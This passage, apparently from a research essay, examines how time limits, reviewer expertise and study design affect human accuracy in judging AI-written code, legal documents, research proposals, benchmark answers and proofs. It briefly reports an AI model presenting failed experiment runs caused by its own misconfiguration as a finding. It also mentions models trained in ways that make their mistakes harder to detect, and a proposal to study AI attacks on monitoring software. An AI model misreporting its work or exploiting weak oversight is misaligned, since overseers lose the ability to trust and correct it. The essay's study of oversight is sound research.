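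None of these findings shows how accurately people judge a current model within a time limit, and AI graders may be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped people correct themselves, but Claude Sonnet 4, when given a mistaken belief, was right 13% of the time before a debate and 8% afterwards. Some other AI models benefited from debate. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions written for a small verifier also suited people, but only on simple mathematics and with a verifier of the right size. A verifier as large as the model it checked led to solutions that were hard to follow.

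*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops an idea that Kirchner and colleagues suggested. One model solves the problem, and a separate "translator" rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it. The solver's accuracy then does not have to suffer for the sake of clarity. The experiments used small, older models and no human judges, so it is still unknown whether the translated solutions would help a person who has 45 seconds to check them.

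### Whether more time would recover the loss

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Kirchner and colleagues asked people to judge the same outputs under a longer time limit, so their results cannot show whether training made errors slower to find or impossible for the judges to find.

The exponential formula introduced earlier shows how different these two possibilities are. In the programming experiment, accuracy at a ten-minute limit fell from 68.7% to 54.3% after training. If we assume a chance level of 50% and a ceiling of 85% before training, we can calculate what each possibility requires. If training only slowed judges down and did not change the ceiling, the time scale must have grown from 13 minutes to 76. If the time scale stayed at 13 minutes, the ceiling must have dropped to 58%.

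| Time limit | Accuracy if judges became slower | Accuracy if the ceiling dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 54% | 54% |
| 30 minutes | 61% | 57% |
| 60 minutes | 69% | 58% |

An hour would recover the whole loss under one explanation and about a quarter of it under the other. The 85% is a guess, but the example shows why the time limit would have to be much longer. With 30 minutes, the two predictions differ by only four points, which a study with ten judges could easily miss.

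The closest existing test gave people new information instead of more time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on ratings from an AI model playing the customer. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had seen some of the consequences of its choice. Then 200 real people each used one version to choose a product with a required feature, such as 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot out of five, and those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

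| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after seeing consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. Liang and colleagues therefore show that people can correct their verdict on a conversation once they know the relevant fact. Extra time would help in the same way only if judges used it to find that fact. These shoppers could not have found it by thinking longer, because the product details were hidden and the chatbot was their only source.

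## Records of how long judges took

A time–accuracy curve made by sorting old judgments by duration can be wrong even about whether extra time helps, because the time taken depends on both the judge and the item. Developers may be tempted to use one anyway, since recording how long each judgment takes costs almost nothing, while having people judge the same outputs again under a longer time limit is expensive.

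People take longer to judge hard items and get more of them wrong, but careful judges are also slower than others and more often right. Slow judgments can therefore look either more or less accurate than fast ones in the records. Pavão's users were more accurate when they answered slowly, Farashahi's participants were mostly less accurate when they did, and Parrish and colleagues found no relationship between time and accuracy.

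### Slower judgments can be worse even when time helps

Suppose judges check 100 easy answers and 100 hard ones, usually spending one minute on each easy answer and three minutes on each hard one.

| | Judged in 1 minute | Judged in 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy answers | 80 answers, 90% correct | 20 answers, 95% correct |
| Hard answers | 20 answers, 55% correct | 80 answers, 65% correct |
| All answers | 100 answers, 83% correct | 100 answers, 71% correct |

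The two extra minutes raise accuracy by five points on easy answers and by ten on hard ones. Yet the slower judgments are 12 points less accurate overall, because most of them are about hard answers. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A developer who saw only the bottom row might shorten the time limit, which would lower accuracy on both kinds of answer.

Differences between judges can create the opposite error, making extra time look more helpful than it is. Suppose one judge takes three minutes per answer and scores 85%, another takes one minute and scores 65%, and neither would score differently at another speed. In the records, two more minutes would appear to add 20 points, but slowing down the second judge would not raise that judge's score.

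Differences in experience also make these records harder to interpret. Soprano (*In Crowd Veritas*, 2023) collected thousands of judgments from non-experts about whether statements were true, and found that quality depended partly on the workers' experience and improved over time in repeated studies. If practised workers also get faster, which seems likely, the quickest fact-checks will often come from the best fact-checkers. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each person about the same claim three times.

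### Finding a fault takes time

Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, timed people as they rated AI answers to 300 questions about climate change. The answers came from seven models available in autumn 2023, including GPT-4. Three people with a relevant education rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clarity, accuracy and completeness.

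Judges gave high ratings faster than low ones, partly because the form required them to say what was wrong when they gave a 1 or a 2. But the same trend appeared among ratings of 3 to 5, which required no explanation, and between ratings of 1 and 2, both of which required one.

The time taken therefore seems to depend partly on what the rater finds, since a rater who suspects an error will probably stop and reread. Raters also saw GPT-4's critiques of some answers. The critiques of accuracy and completeness included quoted evidence when they contradicted an answer, so a flawed answer may have come with more to read.

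When rejections take longer than approvals, slow judgments can look inaccurate even if time has no effect on accuracy. Suppose that 90 of 100 outputs are right, and that a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. The judge makes 85 approvals, of which 81 are correct (95%), and 15 rejections, of which six are correct (40%). If every approval takes one minute and every rejection takes two, accuracy appears to fall from 95% to 40% with the extra minute. But most of the rejections are mistaken mainly because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones, and judging faster would not make the judge more accurate.

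### How fast to inspect code

Software engineers have studied review speed since the 1970s, when Michael Fagan proposed rules for inspecting code in teams. Under his rules, each inspector prepares by reading about 100 lines an hour and never more than 200. The team then meets for at most two hours, covering about 125 lines an hour and never more than 250.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tested the limit of 200 lines an hour with data from the Personal Software Process, a course in which programmers write about ten small programs, log their time and defects, and review their own designs and code. In two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, slower reviews found a larger share of the defects, even after adjusting for the programmer's ability and other factors. Programmers who stayed within the limit found nearly two-thirds of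 the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. Kemerer and Paulk therefore endorse the limit, which means spending at least 30 minutes on a 100-line program.

An earlier thesis based on data from the same course, Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, explains how such an adjustment works. Paulk measured ability by the quality of each programmer's first three programs, which they wrote before the course introduced reviews. The model for code reviews was

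$$\text{share found} = \beta_0 + \beta_1(\text{ability}) + \beta_2(\text{size}) + \beta_3(\text{coding time}) + \beta_4(\text{review time})$$

with both times in hours per thousand lines. The coefficient $\beta_4$ estimates how much more a slower review finds when ability, program size and coding time are the same. It came to between two and four percentage points. For a 100-line program, that is two to four points for every six extra minutes.

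Paulk also fitted mixed models, which account for differences between programmers that the ability score misses, but used them to predict defects in testing rather than the share of defects found in reviews. The simple averages below are unadjusted. Some are given as ranges because the result depends on whether Paulk left out extreme cases.

| Type of review | Defects found, faster than 200 lines an hour | Defects found, 200 lines an hour or slower |
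|---|---|---|
| Code, programs in C | 42% | 52–53% |
| Code, programs in C++ | 44% | 53–55% |
| Design, programs in C | 48% | 67% |
| Design, programs in C++ | 50% | 57–60% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Paulk found no speed at which reviews suddenly improved, so 200 lines an hour is a convenient limit rather than a threshold.

The adjustment probably leaves some confounding. The ability score reflects how well people write programs and had almost no relationship with the share of defects they found in code reviews, so a slow, meticulous reviewer could have the same score as a hasty one. Coding time is a rough measure of difficulty, and programmers found a smaller share of the defects in programs that had taken longer to write. If programmers counted the time they spent noting or fixing defects, finding them may also have lengthened the reviews, as seems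 to have happened with the climate answers. The four factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in the share found.

Paulk found the opposite pattern in 162 team inspections from a long-running project with strict quality controls. Teams that exceeded 250 lines an hour found 72% of the defects, and slower teams found 61%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Paulk suggests that the project's checks made up for one another's weaknesses. Another possible explanation is that experienced teams moved quickly through simple modules and slowed down for complicated ones.

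CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever* allows a much faster pace, recommending that reviewers stay under 500 lines an hour. It covers 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which ended in 2006, and compares speed with the number of defects found per thousand lines. That number is harder to interpret than the share of defects found, because a low number can mean a hurried review or good code. The article is also linked to the company that sold the review software.

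### Reviewing code written by AI

The older rates may be too fast for AI-written code. Programmers on the course reviewed their code before compiling it, so their defects included mistakes that a compiler would have caught. Today's coding tools can usually compile and test code before a person reads it, and the errors that remain are probably harder to find. The programmers also knew what their own code was supposed to do, but someone reviewing AI-written code has to work that out first.

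Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before October 2021, but certain passages were labelled as generated by a language model. Each of these passages had the label for only some participants.

Participants looked at code for longer when it was labeled as AI-written. They spent about five seconds longer on a six-line passage, which took 15 seconds on average, and 15 seconds (60%) longer on a more complex passage of 25 lines. Believing that an AI wrote the code can therefore be enough to change the time taken. But the participants' eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they read no more thoroughly.

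Khojah and colleagues put faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them. Participants had at most ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines. Even someone who used all ten minutes was reviewing at 460 lines an hour, more than twice the limit Kemerer and Paulk endorse.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as written by a person or by an AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In the eye-tracking experiment, complex code also took longer to read. So reviewers may miss the most errors in the code that takes longest to review, and slow reviews can then look bad because the code was difficult.

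A study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also describe, comes closest to linking effort with results. The students checked and repaired AI-generated code. Telling them that a language model had written it increased some kinds of checking and improved some aspects of their performance. However, they may have done better because they looked in different places, so the result does not show how much extra time helps.

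*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost none to about 90%. Each reviewer's load doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, but the share of changes that developers later had to reverse or fix did not rise.

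Reviewers may therefore have lost little by hurrying. But automated tools reviewed more of the changes than people did, and may have caught what people missed. Some errors may also still be undiscovered. He and colleagues measured the days and hours between a change's first review and its approval or rejection, including time when nobody was looking at the change.

Records from other companies also suggest that people are reviewing less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by about half since early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI use. Developers surveyed or interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) linked AI-written code to heavier workloads, fatigue and shallower reviews.

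However, *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites a 91% increase in review time per pull request in teams that use AI heavily. These findings are compatible if the 91% includes waiting time, because a change may wait longer for a reviewer who then spends less time reading it.

These studies do not measure how the share of errors that reviewers find in AI-written code changes with review time, so they cannot confirm or replace the older rates. A team could start with a maximum of 200 lines an hour, but its reviewers may not find half the errors at that speed.

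### Separating the effect of time from everything else

An analyst can remove some of the confounding by comparing judgments of the same item and judgments by the same person. In the invented example with easy and hard answers, comparing like with like recovers the gains of five and ten points. With many judges and items, a suitable model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i + b_j + \beta \ln t_{ij}$$

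Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that judge $i$ is right about item $j$, $a_i$ is the judge's skill, $b_j$ is how easy the item is, and $t_{ij}$ is the time taken. If $\beta$ is positive, judges tend to be right more often when they take longer than expected for that judge and item.

Even this comparison can mislead, because a judge who spends unusually long on an item may be confused by it or may have found something suspicious. Experimenters can rule out these explanations only by setting the time limits themselves, ideally at random.

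Judges often leave time unused, so it also helps to divide the change in accuracy by the change in time taken. In Rahbariasl's experiment with news articles, judges who were allowed 45 more seconds used only eight more, and false acceptance fell by seven points. It fell by 0.16 points per extra second allowed, or 0.9 points per extra second used. The second figure is valid only if the limit affected judges solely through the time they took. A tight limit might also make people anxious, and then that figure would overstate the benefit of time.

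Experimenters also need to know which outputs are wrong, and planting errors is the simplest way to be sure. Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 climate questions and answers, each with one specific fault, and had three people check every answer. Of the faults, 83% were found by at least one person, 60% by at least two, and 33% by all three. The average person therefore found 59%, the mean of these three figures. With GPT-4's critiques, the average was 71%.

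Some faults were evidently hard for everyone. If each person had the same 59% chance of finding each fault, at least one of the three would have found about 93% of them, but together they found only 83%. An experimenter should therefore test the same faults under every time limit.

The scoring should distinguish between noticing a fault and rejecting the output. Every rater marked one climate answer as inaccurate, but this counted as a miss because they chose "incorrect" as the reason, when the fault was that the answer relied on anecdotal evidence. A reviewer can also notice a fault and still approve the output. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, an AI reviewer approved 28 faulty code changes but correctly described the fault in 16 of them, so more time to search for faults would not have helped with those 16.

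The eye-tracking experiment could become a test of review time with few changes. The researchers could randomly vary the time limit instead of the label, giving reviewers 10 or 25 minutes per file, and count the planted faults they find. The longer limit would allow a pace below 200 lines an hour. Each reviewer would work under both limits, and each file would appear equally often under each. With 32 reviewers, four files and three faults per file, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points, if every fault counted as an independent trial. Detecting a ten-point difference, like the one between fast and slow code reviews in Paulk's data, would take about twice as many reviewers.

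## Expert review lasting minutes, hours or days

Almost no studies have randomly varied how many hours experts spend on a judgment. Most studies of long reviews report only how long a group of experts took and either how accurate they were or how often they agreed with one another. These studies cannot show whether another hour would have helped.

The reason is probably cost. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of lawyers judging AI-written legal documents, values a large-firm lawyer's time at $1,000 an hour. At that rate, the 105-hour experiment in the earlier example would cost $105,000 per lawyer, and its longest time limit would still be only 32 minutes.

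### Half an hour without the right training

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) built *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web. Specialists wrote the questions, so the results are evidence about hard questions rather than about AI outputs. Other specialists in the same subject, who had a doctorate or were studying for one, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered only 34% correctly, even though they could use the whole web and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. The headline results give no comparable time for the specialists.

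Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. After half an hour of research, the non-experts scored nine points above that. By the formula used earlier for timed reading, they knew the answer to about 12% of the questions, and the specialists knew about 53%. Leaving out clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards raises their raw score to 74%.

If the non-experts were only slower and could eventually reach the specialists' 65%, the exponential formula would give a time scale of about two hours, and they would reach 60% after four hours per question. That is probably too optimistic, because a biologist with a question about quantum mechanics may need months of study before the relevant pages make sense, and until then their accuracy would stay close to chance. With enough time, non-experts could in principle become as accurate as specialists, who were once beginners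 too, but no employer would set a time limit that long.

The gap would be smaller on ordinary science questions, because the writers earned bonuses for questions that specialists got right and non-experts got wrong. The non-experts also had to find the answer themselves, whereas a reviewer who checks an AI's worked solution has more information. However, the judges in Recchia's experiment saw GPT-4's answers and still did no better than if they had deferred to it.

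### Specialists with about five minutes

*Humanity's Last Exam* had qualified reviewers, but they had little time. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected questions from specialists in many fields and kept those that leading AI models failed to answer. Specialists then reviewed the questions, but they did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than about five minutes. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes per question.

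A reviewer who follows this rule can catch an answer that contradicts a textbook, but has to trust whoever wrote the question if disproving the answer means reading three papers. The rule therefore works like a time limit, since reviewers properly check only the items they can verify quickly and let the rest through.

Selecting questions that AI models fail makes this worse, because models also "fail" a question when its official answer is wrong. As an invented example, suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong official answers. If models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly, 190 of those survive the selection. Nearly all of the 50 flawed questions survive too, since a model would have to make the same mistake as the writer to be marked right. Wrong answers then make up 21% of the remaining questions, up from 5%. Reviewers therefore face a much higher error rate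 than the writers' own, and most of the remaining errors are answers that a specialist believed were correct.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in 2025. Using human experts and its own software, it found that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models could not answer, and released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

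The organisers replied by running their own check and revising the paper. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with the official answer on about 18% of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The figure rose to 25% when one expert's disagreement was enough to count, so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from how each side counted. Specialists and published papers can contradict an answer that is right.

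On either count, the first review accepted many answers that other specialists later rejected. Extra time may be only part of the reason the auditors caught them. The auditors also had better search tools, and they were looking for wrong answers, whereas the original reviewers also had to judge whether a question was clear and hard enough. To isolate the effect of time, the organisers could give new reviewers either five minutes or an hour to check the same flawed questions.

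### Professional work without an answer key

Unlike multiple-choice questions, legal memos and research plans usually have no official answer, so researchers often report how much experts agree with each other. Three benchmarks also record how long the experts took: *GDPval*, which compares AI models with professionals in 44 occupations; Yang and colleagues' study of lawyers; and the test of research judgment in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026).

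| Benchmark | Time per judgment | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Over an hour on average | 71% | How often two experts agree |
| Yang and colleagues | Median of 1.9 minutes | 67% | How often a lawyer prefers the document that was meant to be better |
| Baig and colleagues | About 10 minutes per proposal | 77% | How often a researcher's confident choice matches other researchers' scores |

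It would be a mistake to read the last two columns as a time–accuracy curve. The tasks differ, and each percentage measures something else.

### What 71% agreement implies

In *GDPval*, graders saw a request with up to 17 reference files and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Professionals needed an average of seven hours to complete such a task. A grader who spends an hour comparing two pieces has about half an hour for each, including the time to read the request and the files. That is enough to notice a missing attachment or a badly laid-out slide, but it may be too little to rebuild a spreadsheet and find a wrong input.

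Agreement of 71% does not mean that graders were right 71% of the time. Suppose one grader picks the better piece with probability $a$ and another with probability $b$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

If the graders are equally good and we ignore ties, which they could also declare, 71% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, five points less than they agreed with each other. Under the same assumptions, this implies that it was right about 75% of the time, seven or eight points less than a human expert.

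Mistakes that graders share have the opposite effect. If two graders both prefer an attractive report with the wrong total to a plain one with the right total, they agree but are both wrong. This could happen on the benchmark, because graders also considered style and format. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the appearance of its work and GPT-5 for accuracy. A grader short of time might well favour Claude's work, since layout is quicker to judge than arithmetic. Longer reviews could then change which model wins without changing how often graders agree.

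With little extra work, researchers could measure part of how accuracy changes with time. Graders could record a provisional choice after 10 and 30 minutes, as Recchia's judges did at fixed stages, and researchers could see how many choices changed by the end.

### Lawyers who could have taken 20 minutes

Yang and colleagues asked 51 lawyers to judge documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks, such as explaining when a warrant expires or outlining a reply brief in support of a motion to dismiss. To vary quality without relying on anyone's opinion, the researchers told the model to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including precision and depth of analysis. They then used the order of those instructed levels as the ground truth for ranking the documents.

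For some tasks, the lawyers compared the three documents in pairs. For others, they scored each document against a rubric, a list of points an expert had written for the task. The instructions encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgment. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.7 minutes.

The lawyers can hardly have read everything closely. Judging from the differences in length that Yang and colleagues report, the three documents for a typical task probably came to around 4,000 words, which takes 17 minutes to read at average speed, but three comparisons at the median time take less than six minutes. Some lawyers will have read carefully for the first comparison and relied on memory for the other two, but most probably skimmed.

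The lawyers preferred the document that was meant to be better 67% of the time. The slower half of their judgments matched the intended order more often than the faster half (71% against 65%). Extra time could explain the difference, but because nobody assigned the lawyers to work slowly or quickly, it could also be that conscientious lawyers were both slower and better at judging.

Scoring with the rubric took more than twice as long and matched the intended order less often, only 54% of the time. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single rubric item, the two documents got the same points, so the lawyers spent the extra minutes on a list that mostly didn't separate good work from excellent work. Extra time helps only if the judging method lets judges use it on differences that matter.

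Two lawyers who compared the same two quality levels for a task preferred the same level 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. Moderately accurate judges should agree about this often. If each lawyer matches the intended order 67% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the formula predicts 56% agreement. Agreement rises to 66% when each lawyer is compared with the majority of the other lawyers instead of a single colleague. A reader who compares agreement figures from different benchmarks therefore needs to know whether each figure measures agreement with one person or with a group.

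The lawyers' pooled verdicts, 11 to 23 for each comparison within a task, ranked excellent work above intermediate work, as intended, in 97% of the tasks. That accuracy is high for judgments that took about two minutes each, but it measures how well the lawyers recovered the order set by the instructions, and there was a much simpler way to do that.

The simpler way was to pick the longer document, which would have matched the intended order 99% of the time because Claude wrote more when told to be excellent. To find out how much the lawyers relied on length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of them repeat 300 comparisons with a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell from 70% to 44%.

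Under a simple model in which length helps and hurts by the same amount, lawyers would have preferred the excellent document about 57% of the time if length had favoured neither document. That is only seven points above chance after two minutes of review. But the longer documents may also have contained more useful analysis, and the rewritten ones may have improved in ways other than length. The experiment cannot separate a bias towards length from a sensible preference for thoroughness.

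More years in practice did not help either. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. Senior lawyers may have been worse at the task, or they may have disliked long memos for good reasons. In *GPQA*, expertise clearly raised accuracy because specialists could work out the answers. In this study, the intended order came from the instructions given to a model, so an expert who disagreed with the result was counted as wrong.

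The researchers also made the task difficult on purpose. When they varied quality in other ways, an AI judge could tell the outputs apart up to 90% of the time, so they chose a subtler method. The 67% therefore depends on that choice as well as on the lawyers' ability and the time they took.

### Ten minutes on a research proposal

In Baig and colleagues' benchmark, 10 AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in response to 45 prompts. One proposal would test whether an AI system is more successful at attacking the software that monitors it when it can observe how that software behaves. Judging such a proposal means predicting whether the work is feasible and whether anyone will learn something useful from it.

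Four researchers rated the three proposals for each prompt. They had 90 minutes for five prompts, or six minutes per proposal. They then discussed their disagreements on those prompts in pairs for 60 minutes, or another four minutes per proposal, before revising their scores.

The discussion did not make researchers agree more in general. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, so partners who had persuaded each other would not count as agreeing.

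| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Agreement rose only among judgments in which researchers had strong confidence, and the 68% figure comes from just 65 comparisons. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their opinions were solid, and it may also have corrected some plain misreadings. Agreement on the other judgments stayed around the 50% that guessing would produce, despite the four extra minutes.

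The benchmark's 77% figure comes from a narrower selection of pairs. Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They then estimated how often other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal. So 77% is the rate at which experienced people agree about the clearest cases after about 10 minutes per proposal. On an ordinary pair, two researchers agreed about half the time, which is no better than chance.

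Baig and colleagues accurately describe the benchmark as scoring agreement with researchers' preferences. To learn which proposals were better, someone would have to carry out the research, which would take months for each one. The study doesn't show whether researchers given a day per proposal to read related papers and try a small pilot would agree more or find better reasons to disagree.

### Grading against an employer's standard

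Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, grades models by the standards it applies to its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. In the October round, the leading models met 65% of the rubric items. In November, Hong found that none of six models met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

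The October summary reports neither how long the grading took nor how often two graders agreed, so it provides no data on how accuracy changes with time. Its examples do show how much the time needed to judge an output can vary within one job. Claude Fable 5.1 drew a chart so crowded that a designer could reject it at a glance. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

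The result in that write-up looks plausible. To catch the mistake, a reader has to ask why so many runs failed and then check the settings or raw outputs. Hong and colleagues knew what the task required, which presumably helped. A time limit based on the charts would be far too short for the experiments.

### Checking a mathematical proof

A proof is either valid or not, so a specialist with unlimited time should judge proofs with close to 100% accuracy. Checking a proof can take a very long time, though, and the famous examples are proofs written by people. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Nick Katz, one of the referees, spent about two months on a single part of the manuscript before his questions exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year, and help from Richard Taylor, to repair it.

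Katz's accuracy in judging Wiles's proof would have risen in a single jump. For weeks he found only small points that Wiles could clear up, and if he had given a verdict then, he would have accepted a flawed proof.

Referees sometimes cannot check a whole proof, even after years of work. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not check all of the computer calculations. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check.

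AI systems can now produce proofs much faster than people can referee them. Suppose a company posts 700 AI-written proofs at once and withdraws three the next day over a sign error. The one-day gap doesn't show how many hours anyone spent checking those three, or how many of the other 697 anyone had read closely by then. Three in 700 is therefore the share of papers in which someone had found a fatal error within a day, and the share that contain one could be much higher.

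Suppose also that 300 of the papers come with code that a computer can check, which leaves 400 without it. At a week per paper, a specialist would need about eight years of full-time work to check those 400. Katz and the referees who checked Hales's work took much longer than a week.

### What a proof checker leaves for people

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. A person or an AI has to write both the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean passes the finished proof to a small core program, the kernel, which tests each step. If a wrong sign makes a step invalid, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter how long it is or how convincing it looks.

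Using a checker removes the slowest part of refereeing, because a human judge no longer has to follow thousands of steps and risk getting tired partway through. A fluent explanation also doesn't affect the checker's result, which is an advantage if training has made a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

The judge still has to decide whether the formal theorem says what its author meant. Suppose a problem asks whether

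$$a^5 + b^5 + c^5 = d^5$$

has a solution in positive whole numbers. If the formal version leaves out the word "positive", setting all four numbers to zero solves it. The checker will accept that proof in an instant, and it will be right to, because the proof is valid. It just answers a question that nobody asked.

Definitions can cause subtler trouble. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, because every such expression must have a value. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a theorem that looks right but means something different in a few cases. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them and the proof is worthless.

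The time this takes depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. A mathematician might need a few minutes for an equation like the one above. The statement of a theorem in a specialised area may rest on dozens of definitions, and a judge who doesn't know the field is in the same position as the non-experts in *GPQA*. The judge should also confirm that the proof has no steps marked as unproved, which Lean allows, and that it adds no axioms of its own. Lean can list both automatically.

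People also have to decide whether the written paper and the code make the same argument. A paper can contain a false lemma that the formal proof never uses, and another mathematician might rely on the lemma. Whether the result is new or interesting is a matter of expert opinion, as with research proposals, and more time may not bring experts closer to agreement.

The checker can give a judge some help with the statement itself. If a definition is right, certain simple facts should follow from it, such as that a particular example satisfies it and another doesn't. The judge can ask for proofs of those facts and let the computer check them. If someone had tried this with the fifth powers and asked whether all zeros counted as a solution, they would have noticed the missing word immediately.

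## How much accuracy a larger labelling budget can buy

A developer with a fixed labelling budget can spend it on longer judgments, more judges per item or more items. The developer could also buy fewer minutes from better-qualified judges, or tools that help judges find errors. In a typical version of this choice, from *Clean or Annotate* (2021), a budget of 12,000 labels can cover 12,000 training examples once or 4,000 examples three times.

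A sensible rule is to spend each minute where its marginal gain is worth most. Suppose item $i$ has had $t_i$ minutes, its time–accuracy curve is $A_i$, and a correct verdict on it is worth $v_i$. The next minute should then go to the item with the largest

$$v_i \, A_i'(t_i)$$

where $A_i'$ is the slope of the curve. The rule finds the best division as long as every curve flattens steadily. It breaks down when judges have to read before they can judge, because the slope is zero while they read and a new item would never get its first minute. A developer then has to compare whole blocks of time, such as five minutes on a new item against five more on an old one.

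The value of a correct verdict depends on what it is used for. A model can often learn from training labels despite scattered mistakes, but it also learns any mistake that judges make consistently, as happened with models trained against hurried judges. Mistakes have little effect on a model's average score if they cancel out. When the aim is to catch a rare serious error, nearly all the value lies in judging a few items correctly, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

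### One long judgment or three short ones

Take the illustrative curve from the start, with a chance level of 50%, a ceiling of 85% and a time scale of two minutes, and suppose the developer can afford eight minutes per item. One judge who uses all eight minutes is right 84.4% of the time. Three judges with 2 minutes 40 seconds each are right only 75.8% of the time individually, but the developer can go with the majority. If each judge is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

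$$q = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which comes to 85.2%. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for any odd number of judges. Shortening the judgments costs 8.6 points and voting wins back 9.5, so three judges are slightly better than one.

Two small changes to the assumptions reverse the result.

| Assumption | One judge, 8 min | Each of three judges, 2 min 40 s | Majority of three |
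|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 84.4% | 75.8% | 85.2% |
| 30% of items are coin-flips | 84.4% | 75.8% | 81.7% |
| One minute of reading first | 83.9% | 69.8% | 78.1% |

In the second row, judges can only guess on 30% of the items, however long they take. The average curve is the same as before, so judges must do better on the remaining items, where each is right 86.8% of the time after 2 minutes 40 seconds. A majority vote of three raises that to 95.2%. On the items where judges can only guess, the majority is still right only half the time, so overall accuracy is $0.7 \times 95.2\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 81.7\%$. One long judgment is more accurate than three short ones once judges can only guess on more than about 11% of the items.

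The same 81.7% follows from a more pessimistic assumption. Suppose that 15% of items mislead people more the longer they look, so accuracy on these falls from 50% towards zero while accuracy on the rest rises towards 100%. The average curve is again identical, and so is the majority's score. Both patterns have some support. Longer viewing made people worse at spotting StyleGAN faces, and Recchia's judges grew surer of wrong AI answers as they researched them. A developer therefore cannot work out how many judges to use from the average curve alone, and also needs several verdicts on each item to see whether the mistakes are concentrated on the same items.

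In the third row, errors are independent again, but each judge spends the first minute reading. Three judges use three of the eight minutes for reading, compared with one minute for a single judge, and each has only 1 minute 40 seconds left for judging. In this example, even about ten seconds of reading per judge is enough to cancel the advantage of having three judges. For AI outputs that take several minutes to read, splitting a short budget between judges is usually a mistake.

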